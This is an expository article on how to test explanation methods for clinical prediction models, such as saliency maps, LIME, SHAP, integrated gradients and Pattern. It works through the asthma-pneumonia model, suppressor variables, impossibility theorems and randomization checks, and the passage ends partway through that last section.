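# Testing explanations of healthcare models when the correct explanation is unknown

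## Three things an explanation of a clinical model could be checked against

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes information about a patient and estimates something clinicians want to know, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or how likely the patient is to die of it. The inputs can be a table of ages, diagnoses and blood results, the pixels of a scan, or written notes. Developers usually build such a model by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes of many past patients. A simple model may have a few dozen weights, but a neural network, the usual choice for images and text, can have millions, and reading them one by one doesn't explain why a patient received a given score. For this reason, *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026)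 describes the most accurate models in healthcare as black boxes.

An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one patient's data, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. Most methods used in medicine produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature an importance score. On an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. Barbosa and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but does not prescribe heat maps or any other technique. The choice of method matters because the common methods compute different quantities.

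### Five ways of giving credit to inputs

Here, f is the model, x is one patient's input, and xᵢ is one element of x, such as a pixel or a potassium level.

The **gradient** is the oldest of the methods used here. It scores each input by ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for image classifiers, where one backward pass through the network gives the score of every pixel. Maps of these scores tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. A worse problem is that the gradient can be zero for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the input's score is zero, even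 though it alone produced the output.

**Integrated gradients**, their remedy, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat example the input receives its full credit of 1.

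**Grad-CAM** applies only to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map Aᵏ, a coarse grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. The method, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of each map in the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradients within each map to get one weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero: ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In the networks used in the paper, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

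**LIME** explains a prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made many variants of one input by randomly switching off parts of it (words in a text, patches in an image), ran the model f on each variant z, and fitted a short linear formula g to the outputs. A weight π makes variants closer to the original count for more, so the fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with a cap on the number of parts g may include. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient's data, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

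**SHAP** comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the members of a team. The payout here is the gap between the model's output for this patient and its average output. Reveal the patient's inputs one at a time, in some order, and note how far the expected output moves when input i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

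φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of inputs, S runs over the sets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. For a linear model with independent inputs the formula shrinks to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). If a risk score adds 0.05 per year of age and the average patient is 60, an 80-year-old's age receives 0.05 × 20 = 1.

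### The model, the data and the patient

We need a reference explanation, the correct answer to compare against, to judge whether any of these scores is right. An importance score for asthma, for example, could describe the model, meaning that changing the asthma entry changes the output. It could describe the data, meaning that patients with asthma in these records died at a different rate. Or it could describe patients, meaning that asthma makes pneumonia more or less deadly. A user who sees "asthma: −0.3" on a screen cannot tell which of these the number is supposed to be.

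The choice between explaining the model and explaining the data also arises in defining SHAP, which requires deciding what "expected output when only S is known" means. The *interventional* version fills in the unknown inputs with values drawn from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The *observational* version draws them from people who resemble the patient on the known inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two on a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gave BMI a score of zero because the model never received it. Observational SHAP gave it some importance because BMI correlates with inputs the model did receive.

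Chen and colleagues argued that interventional and observational SHAP suit different purposes. For people refused a loan, changing the inputs that interventional SHAP ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that observational SHAP ranked highest. For biology, they used real gene-expression data to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that observational SHAP recovered more of the 40. This second result depended partly on the simulation's design, in which the genes affected the response directly, with no doctor's decision in between. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2026, still describes the choice between the two versions as "a source of controversy".

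Hospital records are full of doctors' decisions, which affect the patterns that models learn. The best-known example is the asthma rule, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A less accurate method that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where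 treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It had 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. Their new model adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so anyone can look at the curve for asthma. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

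The statement "asthma lowers the risk of death" is exactly true of the model, whose asthma term can be read directly, without approximation by LIME or SHAP. It is also true of the data. But it is false as a claim about what asthma does to a person with pneumonia, and dangerous if a hospital acts on it, because asthmatic patients sent home because of the model's prediction would lose the care that kept their death rate down. This is not an error in the explanation method, and a better method would give the same answer.

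How much the falsehood matters depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) judged the same model good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under usual care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An expert can easily repair this kind of model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its curve, but finding everything that needs repair is harder. The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had missed these patterns because its rule learner produced no such rules. According to an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team believed the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone knowing. The project had already dropped the neural networks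 in favor of logistic regression because the researchers feared hidden patterns like this.

### Why nobody has the reference

The model seems the easiest of the three to check against, because its developers hold every weight and can run it on any input, but they lack a definition of "using an input". A model as small as f = min(x₁, x₂) shows the problem. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 gets an output of 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, because it limits the output along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Knowing the full function doesn't settle which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example in the paper that proposed integrated gradients, wrote that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

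Large networks add further problems. A model may put weight on an input that has no link to the outcome, only to cancel noise in another input (a suppressor variable, covered in the next section). Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use a feature". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reviewed how researchers on language models had tried to test explanations and found no standard definition of a model's reasoning process. The researchers relied instead on working assumptions: that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its decisions are similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. The min example, which has two inputs, violates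 the last assumption.

Without an agreed definition of explanation quality, researchers have proposed many ways to measure it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that propose or use automatic measures and sorted them into 41 groups. They also explain why a single odd-looking heat map is hard to interpret. The explanation method may have failed, or it may have worked and exposed a bad model. Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same problem in 2017. They turned to mathematical axioms because every empirical test they could think of could not separate faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artefacts from altering the data.

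Associations in the data seem easier to check against. An analyst can estimate them one column at a time in a table of laboratory values, but a pixel has no fixed meaning from one patient to the next, so an image has no column to test. An association is also a property of a particular collection of records. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the films carried a pneumonia label, with films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Sorting the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A neural network could identify a film's source almost perfectly, recognising 99.95% of those from the NIH. The hospital was therefore a strong and genuine predictor in the pooled data, but useless outside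 it. The pneumonia model trained on the pool had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana.

Causes are the hardest of the three to establish, because the same patient records can fit more than one causal structure. If two inputs correlate, one may influence the other, an unrecorded third factor may influence both, or each may influence the other in a loop. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares these cases for a linear model. Observational Shapley values are the same in all three because they depend only on the correlation. Shapley values that respect cause and effect differ. With a common cause, they equal the scores obtained by ignoring the correlation; with a loop, they equal the observational scores; with a one-way influence, they match neither. An analyst who has only the records cannot tell which set is right. Experiments could settle the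 question, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. They also could not determine why their own model's predicted risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. The possible reasons they listed included overfitting, correlation with other inputs, unmeasured variables and a real effect of retirement.

The third thing an explanation could be checked against is the judgment of clinicians. Researchers often ask them to mark what matters in an image or to rate explanations afterward. A later section covers the outlines that radiologists have drawn on chest X-rays. Marks that record where experts look are weak evidence of which parts of an image a model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg object that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one. Haufe and colleagues add that an expert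 may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that medicine does not yet know, or accept a wrong one because it seems medically plausible.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, sometimes called fidelity, is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert would expect. The asthma curve is completely faithful, but a lung specialist would find it implausible.

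In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system on the same kind of data: 408 positive films, mostly gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. One difference was the style of the laterality markers, the small labels in the background of a film that show which side of the patient is which. The heat maps often highlighted these markers.

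A radiologist would call such a map absurd. DeGrave and colleagues checked it by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film. The marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. The change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the map was implausible but faithful on this point. A map of the same classifier that highlighted only the lungs would have been plausible but would have hidden the problem. The swap shows that the marker affected the prediction, but not that it was the only influence. Some of the maps also highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have picked up real signs of disease too. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals.

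Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case, since it persuades people of something untrue about the model. They also show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. That seems right for clinical use, where the practical question is whether the omissions could hurt a patient.

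### Scoring a heat map against a marked region

Much of the evidence in later sections concerns localization, which is how well a heat map overlaps a region that someone has marked as relevant. Three measures of localization recur, and an image of 10,000 pixels with a marked region of 400 pixels can illustrate them.

*Intersection over union* requires a cut-off that turns the map into a set of highlighted pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues, for instance, kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The score is the number of pixels in both the highlighted set and the marked region, divided by the number in either. If the map highlights 600 pixels, the marked region contains 400, and 300 are in both, the score is 300/(600 + 400 − 300), or about 0.43. Perfect overlap gives 1. The score depends on the cut-off, and a coarse method such as Grad-CAM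 can hardly score well on a lesion smaller than one of its grid cells.

The *hit rate*, or pointing game, uses only the brightest point of the map. An image counts as a hit if that point lies inside the mark, and the score over a set of images is hits/(hits + misses). This method needs no cut-off, but it ignores the rest of the map, and a large mark is easy to hit by luck.

The *area under the precision-recall curve* uses every cut-off. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mark (300/600 = 0.5 in the example), and recall is the share of the mark that the map highlights (300/400 = 0.75). Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a map that ranks every marked pixel above all the others. A random map scores about the share of the image that the mark covers, here 0.04, so the same score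 can be good for a small nodule and poor for an enlarged heart.

The overlap score is calculated the same way whoever drew the region, but its meaning depends on where the region came from. According to the online catalogue that accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, overlap can test faithfulness if the way the data were made fixes the relevant region, but it tests plausibility if a person marked the region. If explanations of the COVID-19 classifier were scored against an outline of the lungs, a map that highlighted only the side marker would get an intersection over union of zero, even if it accurately showed what had moved the prediction.

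## What theory says an explanation can reveal about patients

The asthma term in the pneumonia model was dangerous to act on, but it reflected a pattern in the hospital records. A model can also give a large weight to an input that has no link to the outcome in any records, and the best possible model must sometimes do so. A simple algebraic example with two inputs proves this.

### A model that needs an uninformative input

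Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in people who don't have the disease. Haufe and colleagues use this case to illustrate a suppressor variable, which improves prediction only by cancelling noise in another input. In their formal version, Y is +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without it, half of the patients belong to each group, and the model receives

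X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂.

In this example, X₁ is blood pressure and X₂ is age, both measured from their averages. H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise, independent of Y but correlated with each other because older people have higher blood pressure for reasons other than the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The figures below follow from those values.

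Age (X₂) has the same distribution in both groups, so a model that uses only age is right 50% of the time. With only blood pressure (X₁), the best rule is to predict disease when X₁ is above zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.8 = 0.894, so this rule is right with probability Φ(1/0.894) = 86.8%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A model with both inputs can subtract the part of the noise that age predicts. It computes X₁ − bX₂ = Y + (H₁ − bH₂), where the best b minimizes the variance of the leftover noise, H₁ − bH₂. The covariance of H₁ and H₂ is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 = 0.506, so this variance is 0.8 − 2b(0.506) + 0.5b². Its minimum is 0.288, at b = 0.506/0.5 = 1.012. Accuracy rises to Φ(1/√0.288) = 96.9%. The weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, are 0.703 for blood pressure and −0.711 for age. No other classifier, however complex, can do better on these data.

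Two patients both have blood pressure 0.6 above average. The first is of average age and has a 98% probability of disease. The second is 0.9 above the average age and has a 10% probability, because age accounts for the raised pressure. The model correctly predicts different risks for them, even though knowing either patient's age alone would not change the estimate of their risk.

The size of such a weight depends partly on the inputs' units. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative input's weight. If both inputs here had a standard deviation of 1, age's weight would be smaller, at about 53% of blood pressure's, but still far from zero.

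The same numbers are a problem for removal tests, which delete or replace inputs ranked as important and measure how much performance drops (a later section covers them). Setting every patient's age to the average cuts accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%, and so does training a new model without age. Shuffling the ages among patients cuts it to 80.9%, because the wrong ages add noise. An explanation that ranked age highly would pass all three tests, but the drops in accuracy, though real, are not evidence that age has anything to do with the disease.

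### Which methods give the suppressor a score

Wilming, Haufe and their co-workers turned the example into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. An explanation method has the property if it gives an input a significant non-zero score only when that input is statistically associated with the outcome:

Xⱼ scored as important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

The following table shows the results of several methods for the second patient, who has X₁ = 0.6 and X₂ = 0.9. The model's output is 0.703 × 0.6 − 0.711 × 0.9 = −0.22, so it predicts no disease.

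| Method | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (LIME gives roughly proportional values) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients from the average patient | 0.42 | −0.64 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.42 | −0.64 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Smallest change that flips the prediction | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Accuracy lost when the input is shuffled, in points (all patients) | 46.9 | 16.0 |
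| Pattern (all patients) | 0.91 | 0 |

Only Pattern, a method explained below, gives age a zero. The fifth row is a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input with a different prediction. To match it, the patient would have to become younger.

Haufe and colleagues list the methods shown to lack the property: gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values and both versions of SHAP, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance (the shuffling in the table), pixel flipping, partial dependence plots, and two methods that pass relevance backwards through a network's layers (LRP and deep Taylor decomposition). They add that the result for Shapley values can depend on how one defines the payout. Grad-CAM is not on the list, and it could not be applied to the two-input model, which has no convolutional layers. In the paper by Wilming and colleagues, the methods that assigned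 the suppressor exactly zero importance all used statistics of the training data, including the correlation between the inputs. Methods that examine only the model cannot distinguish weights that cancel noise from weights that add up independent pieces of evidence.

The property is a weak requirement in some ways and too strict in others. A method that scored every input zero would satisfy it. The property also doesn't limit the score of an input with even a slight association with the outcome, and age has some association with most diseases. Wilming and colleagues concede that real suppressors are rarely perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome, and that the right score is unclear when there is some correlation.

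The statistical association property, applied to one input at a time, is too strict when inputs matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, discuss an outcome that is the product of two inputs. If each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, neither alone predicts the product, but together they determine it completely. If the inputs were two gene variants, neither could be called important under this property. Machine learning is used in genetics partly to find such interactions, so the property cannot serve as a general definition of a correct explanation.

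### Readable models and the Pattern repair

The two-input model is a linear formula with two visible weights, about as transparent as a model can be. A reader can see exactly what it computes but can't tell from the formula why a weight is there.

Additive models, such as the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, have the same problem. Users normally read each curve as that input's contribution to the response (*Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, 2025). Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that a curve can rise or fall solely because its input cancels noise in another input. The asthma curve happened to match a real difference in death rates, but someone had to look at the deaths to establish that.

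Pattern, the repair for linear models, comes from a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Haufe and others. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X)), rather than by its weight. In the example, blood pressure has a variance of 1.8 (1 from the disease and 0.8 from noise), so its score is 0.703 × 1.8 − 0.711 × 0.506 = 0.905. The score for age is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 = 0. The two terms cancel because the model has removed age's influence on blood pressure from its output. A drawback for anyone studying the model itself is that a variable the model never received still gets a score if it correlates with the output, as BMI would in the survey model of Chen and colleagues.

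PatternGAM extends the idea to additive models. It fits a logistic regression of the outcome on each fitted curve alone, which yields a rescaled curve bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ. If the original curve carries no information about the outcome on its own, bᵢ is close to zero and the rescaled curve is nearly flat. Clark and colleagues applied this to a model of hospital deaths trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of electronic health records. Some inputs were suppressors in the strict sense, uninformative about death but used by the model. Others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction to their association with death. A third group predicted death on their own, but the full model did not use them. A clinician reading the ordinary curves would have misjudged all three kinds of input.

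*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposed PatternLocal for neural networks and other non-linear models. PatternLocal first fits a simple linear formula around one patient, as LIME does. It then weights the training data towards cases similar to the patient and measures how each input varies with the formula's output. The paper's worked example has inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so x₃ is a suppressor. The gradient with respect to x₃ is x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃, which is rarely zero. However, the three gradients w₁, w₂ and w₃ always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the linear formula is the variance of d multiplied by this sum, so it is also zero.

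The cancellation is exact only if the inputs covary among the nearby cases as they do in the whole dataset. Concentrating on very close neighbours changes those covariances, so part of the suppressor's score remains. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, which a hospital that bought the model may not have. In addition, each input must correspond to the same thing in every case. Gjølbye and colleagues think standardised medical scans meet that requirement better than everyday photographs do. They tested the method on artificial images and still advise treating its maps as suggestive rather than definitive.

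### Shapley values for the model or for the data

Observational SHAP takes account of correlations between inputs. In the table, it halves the age score but leaves it well away from zero, so choosing between interventional and observational SHAP does not settle the matter.

SHAP's scores depend on how the expected output changes as each input is revealed. Revealing age first doesn't change it, because age alone predicts nothing, but revealing age after blood pressure changes it a good deal. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so age, the suppressor, keeps about half of its credit. Interventional SHAP ignores the correlation between the inputs, so the score for age is its weight times its distance from the average.

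*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes other grounds on which researchers have disagreed about the two versions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), recommended the interventional version for almost all purposes because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the observational version for managing risk. They objected that the interventional version fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, so it runs the model on cases that never occur, such as a very high BMI with a very small waist, and can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated inputs.

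Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between interventional and observational SHAP. As the BMI scores showed, only interventional SHAP satisfies the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input that cannot change the output. Observational SHAP shares credit among correlated inputs. For the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1, both methods give a patient with a value of 1 on every input scores of 1, 2 and 3 if the inputs are independent. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the observational scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the interventional scores stay the same. Sharing credit can be useful when a developer has left race out of a model, because observational SHAP can show whether the remaining inputs stand in for it, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis would do this too.

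In their gene experiment, the advantage of observational SHAP also depended on the model. The first model, a lasso, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Elastic net, a related method more popular in that field, spreads its weights across the group, so interventional SHAP reflected the correlations better with that model. Changing the model can therefore achieve some of what people expect from the explanation method.

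Neither version of Shapley values shows what an input means for patients, and the observational version can reverse that meaning. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. The measured glucose is G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U, where C is grams of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat for breakfast. At a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% after 30 grams of carbohydrate and 21% after 60 grams, because the larger meal accounts for more of the reading. Shapley values computed from the data therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

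Diabetes and breakfast both affect glucose, so once the glucose value is known, evidence for one cause is evidence against the other. Statisticians call this collider bias. In a second simulated example, with glucose, long-term average blood sugar and BMI as inputs, a higher BMI on its own raised the probability of diabetes, but the Shapley values for BMI showed the opposite relationship.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other inputs as if an experimenter had set their values, which cuts the link from the disease to the glucose reading. Breakfast then gets a value of zero, and BMI's value becomes positive again. The method needs a correct diagram of which variables cause which. Martin and Haufe wrote the diagram themselves in the two diabetes examples, but they acknowledge that drawing one for real data usually takes expert knowledge and that the method doesn't apply directly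 to images.

### When a score cannot describe the model either

In the examples so far, the weights and curves described the model correctly, and the mistake was reading them as facts about patients. For more flexible models, SHAP and integrated gradients can also describe the model incorrectly.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the property described earlier for integrated gradients, except that the baseline may now be a whole set of patients. Linearity applies when a model adds together a separate function of each input. Each input then gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and developers often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

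The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one input moved within some range around the patient's value. Pick any two possible responses, for instance that the output rises with potassium or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and has to decide which response the model has. Call the worst-case probability of a correct decision *specificity* for models of the first kind and *sensitivity* for models of the second. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

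specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with one input shows why, because completeness fixes that input's score as the output at the patient's value minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline potassium is 4 and the patient's is 6. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 at 4 to 1 at 6, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 at 4 to 2 at 5, then falls to 1 at 6, and keeps falling. Potassium scores +1 in both models, although a small further rise in potassium would increase the output of A and reduce that of B. The proof constructs such pairs for any two responses. It can also construct two models that behave identically around the patient but give any chosen scores.

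The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can take a continuous range of values around the patient's, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the argument extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values, so it covers potassium but not a yes-or-no entry such as asthma. Second, the family of models is rich enough to follow either response near the patient and a different one elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear and logistic regression do not. For a linear model, SHAP reveals the direction of each weight.

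Under these assumptions, a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the input would raise the output, nor does a zero score guarantee that the input has no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison. The theorem doesn't support that inference without further assumptions about the model.

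This is a worst-case result, though, and explanations might be more reliable for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of curves, f(u) = auⁿ − u with a drawn at random, and proved that for a patient at u = 1 and a certain range of baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and measured how the output changed when they moved single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded much. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but those tests changed single pixels, whose individual effects few doctors would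 want to know.

The theorem covers only methods with both properties, so it doesn't rule out others. Despite the failures described earlier, the gradient correctly detects whether the output responds to a small enough change in an input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the input many times and running the model on each version, as the COVID-19 study did when it swapped markers. Such a check tests only the changes the user chose, and altering one input while holding the others fixed may again produce a patient who could not exist.

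*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones.

### The case for scoring the suppressor

Not everyone would count a score on a suppressor as an error. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, themselves distinguish the inputs that influence a model from the inputs associated with the outcome. In the blood-pressure example, both inputs influence the model, but only blood pressure is associated with the outcome. The gradient of −0.71 for age exactly describes its influence on the model, since raising the age entry by one unit lowers the output by 0.71. Removing age also makes the model worse.

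Chen and colleagues think explanation methods should, for most uses, explain the model itself. On this view the −0.71 is correct, and a reader who takes it as a statement about patients is mistaken. A method with the statistical association property would mislead a different reader. An engineer who saw Pattern's zero for age and dropped the column would cut the model's accuracy by ten points. If a software update began to record ages wrongly, the predictions would get worse, and someone relying on an explanation that gave age no importance would not expect it.

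I find no flaw in this reply as far as linear models are concerned, 

but the result of Bilodeau and colleagues weakens it for neural networks. There, a SHAP score may be a poor guide to how the model responds as well as to the patient, so "it correctly describes the model" needs its own evidence.

Even for linear models, "the model uses age" can mean different things. Changing only the age entry in a patient's record changes the output. But if ageing raises blood pressure, a patient who actually grew older would also have a higher reading, and the effects of the two changes on the output would cancel on average. The weight on age is therefore what makes the output uncorrelated with age. Wilming and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. A model may need a weight on sex to avoid confusing that difference with disease,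 and an auditor who saw the weight could mistake the correction for discrimination.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes the effect of suppressors on real explanations as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. The mortality model trained on MIMIC-IV shows that suppressors occur in hospital data.

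Whether the reply is good enough depends on what the reader wants to do with the score. It suffices for finding out which inputs a model needs, tracing a software fault, or working out which entry would have changed a particular prediction. Several common clinical uses need more:

- **Judging a prediction against medical knowledge.** In the flu example that introduced LIME, the doctor decides whether to trust the model by looking at the highlighted symptoms. A doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age might reject the blood-pressure model, which is the best one possible.
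- **Looking for signs or causes of disease.** Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a second, unaffected region to measure noise. A map that highlights both could send researchers to study the wrong one.
- **Checking for spurious signals.** A hospital's marker on a film is a problem if it predicts the label in the training data. An importance score doesn't show whether it does, or whether the model is only correcting for differences between scanners.
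- **Choosing what to treat.** This requires knowledge of causes, and even the statistical association property is too weak for it. Blood pressure in the example has the property's full approval, with a Pattern score of 0.905, but it is a consequence of the disease. A drug that lowered it would lower the model's predicted risk and leave the disease as it was.

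## Randomization checks: does the explanation depend on the model?

If an importance score describes the model, it has to change when the model changes. Anyone with the network can test this without a reference explanation by comparing the trained network's importance scores with those from a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two checks, one that randomizes the network's weights and one that randomizes its training labels. Many researchers now use the weight check, and Dembinsky and colleagues list it among the measures of faithfulness.

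### The two checks step by step

The weight check starts with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and makes the map again, then does the same to the next layer down, and continues until every layer is random. The largest network in the main experiments, an image classifier called Inception v3 trained on everyday photographs, took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

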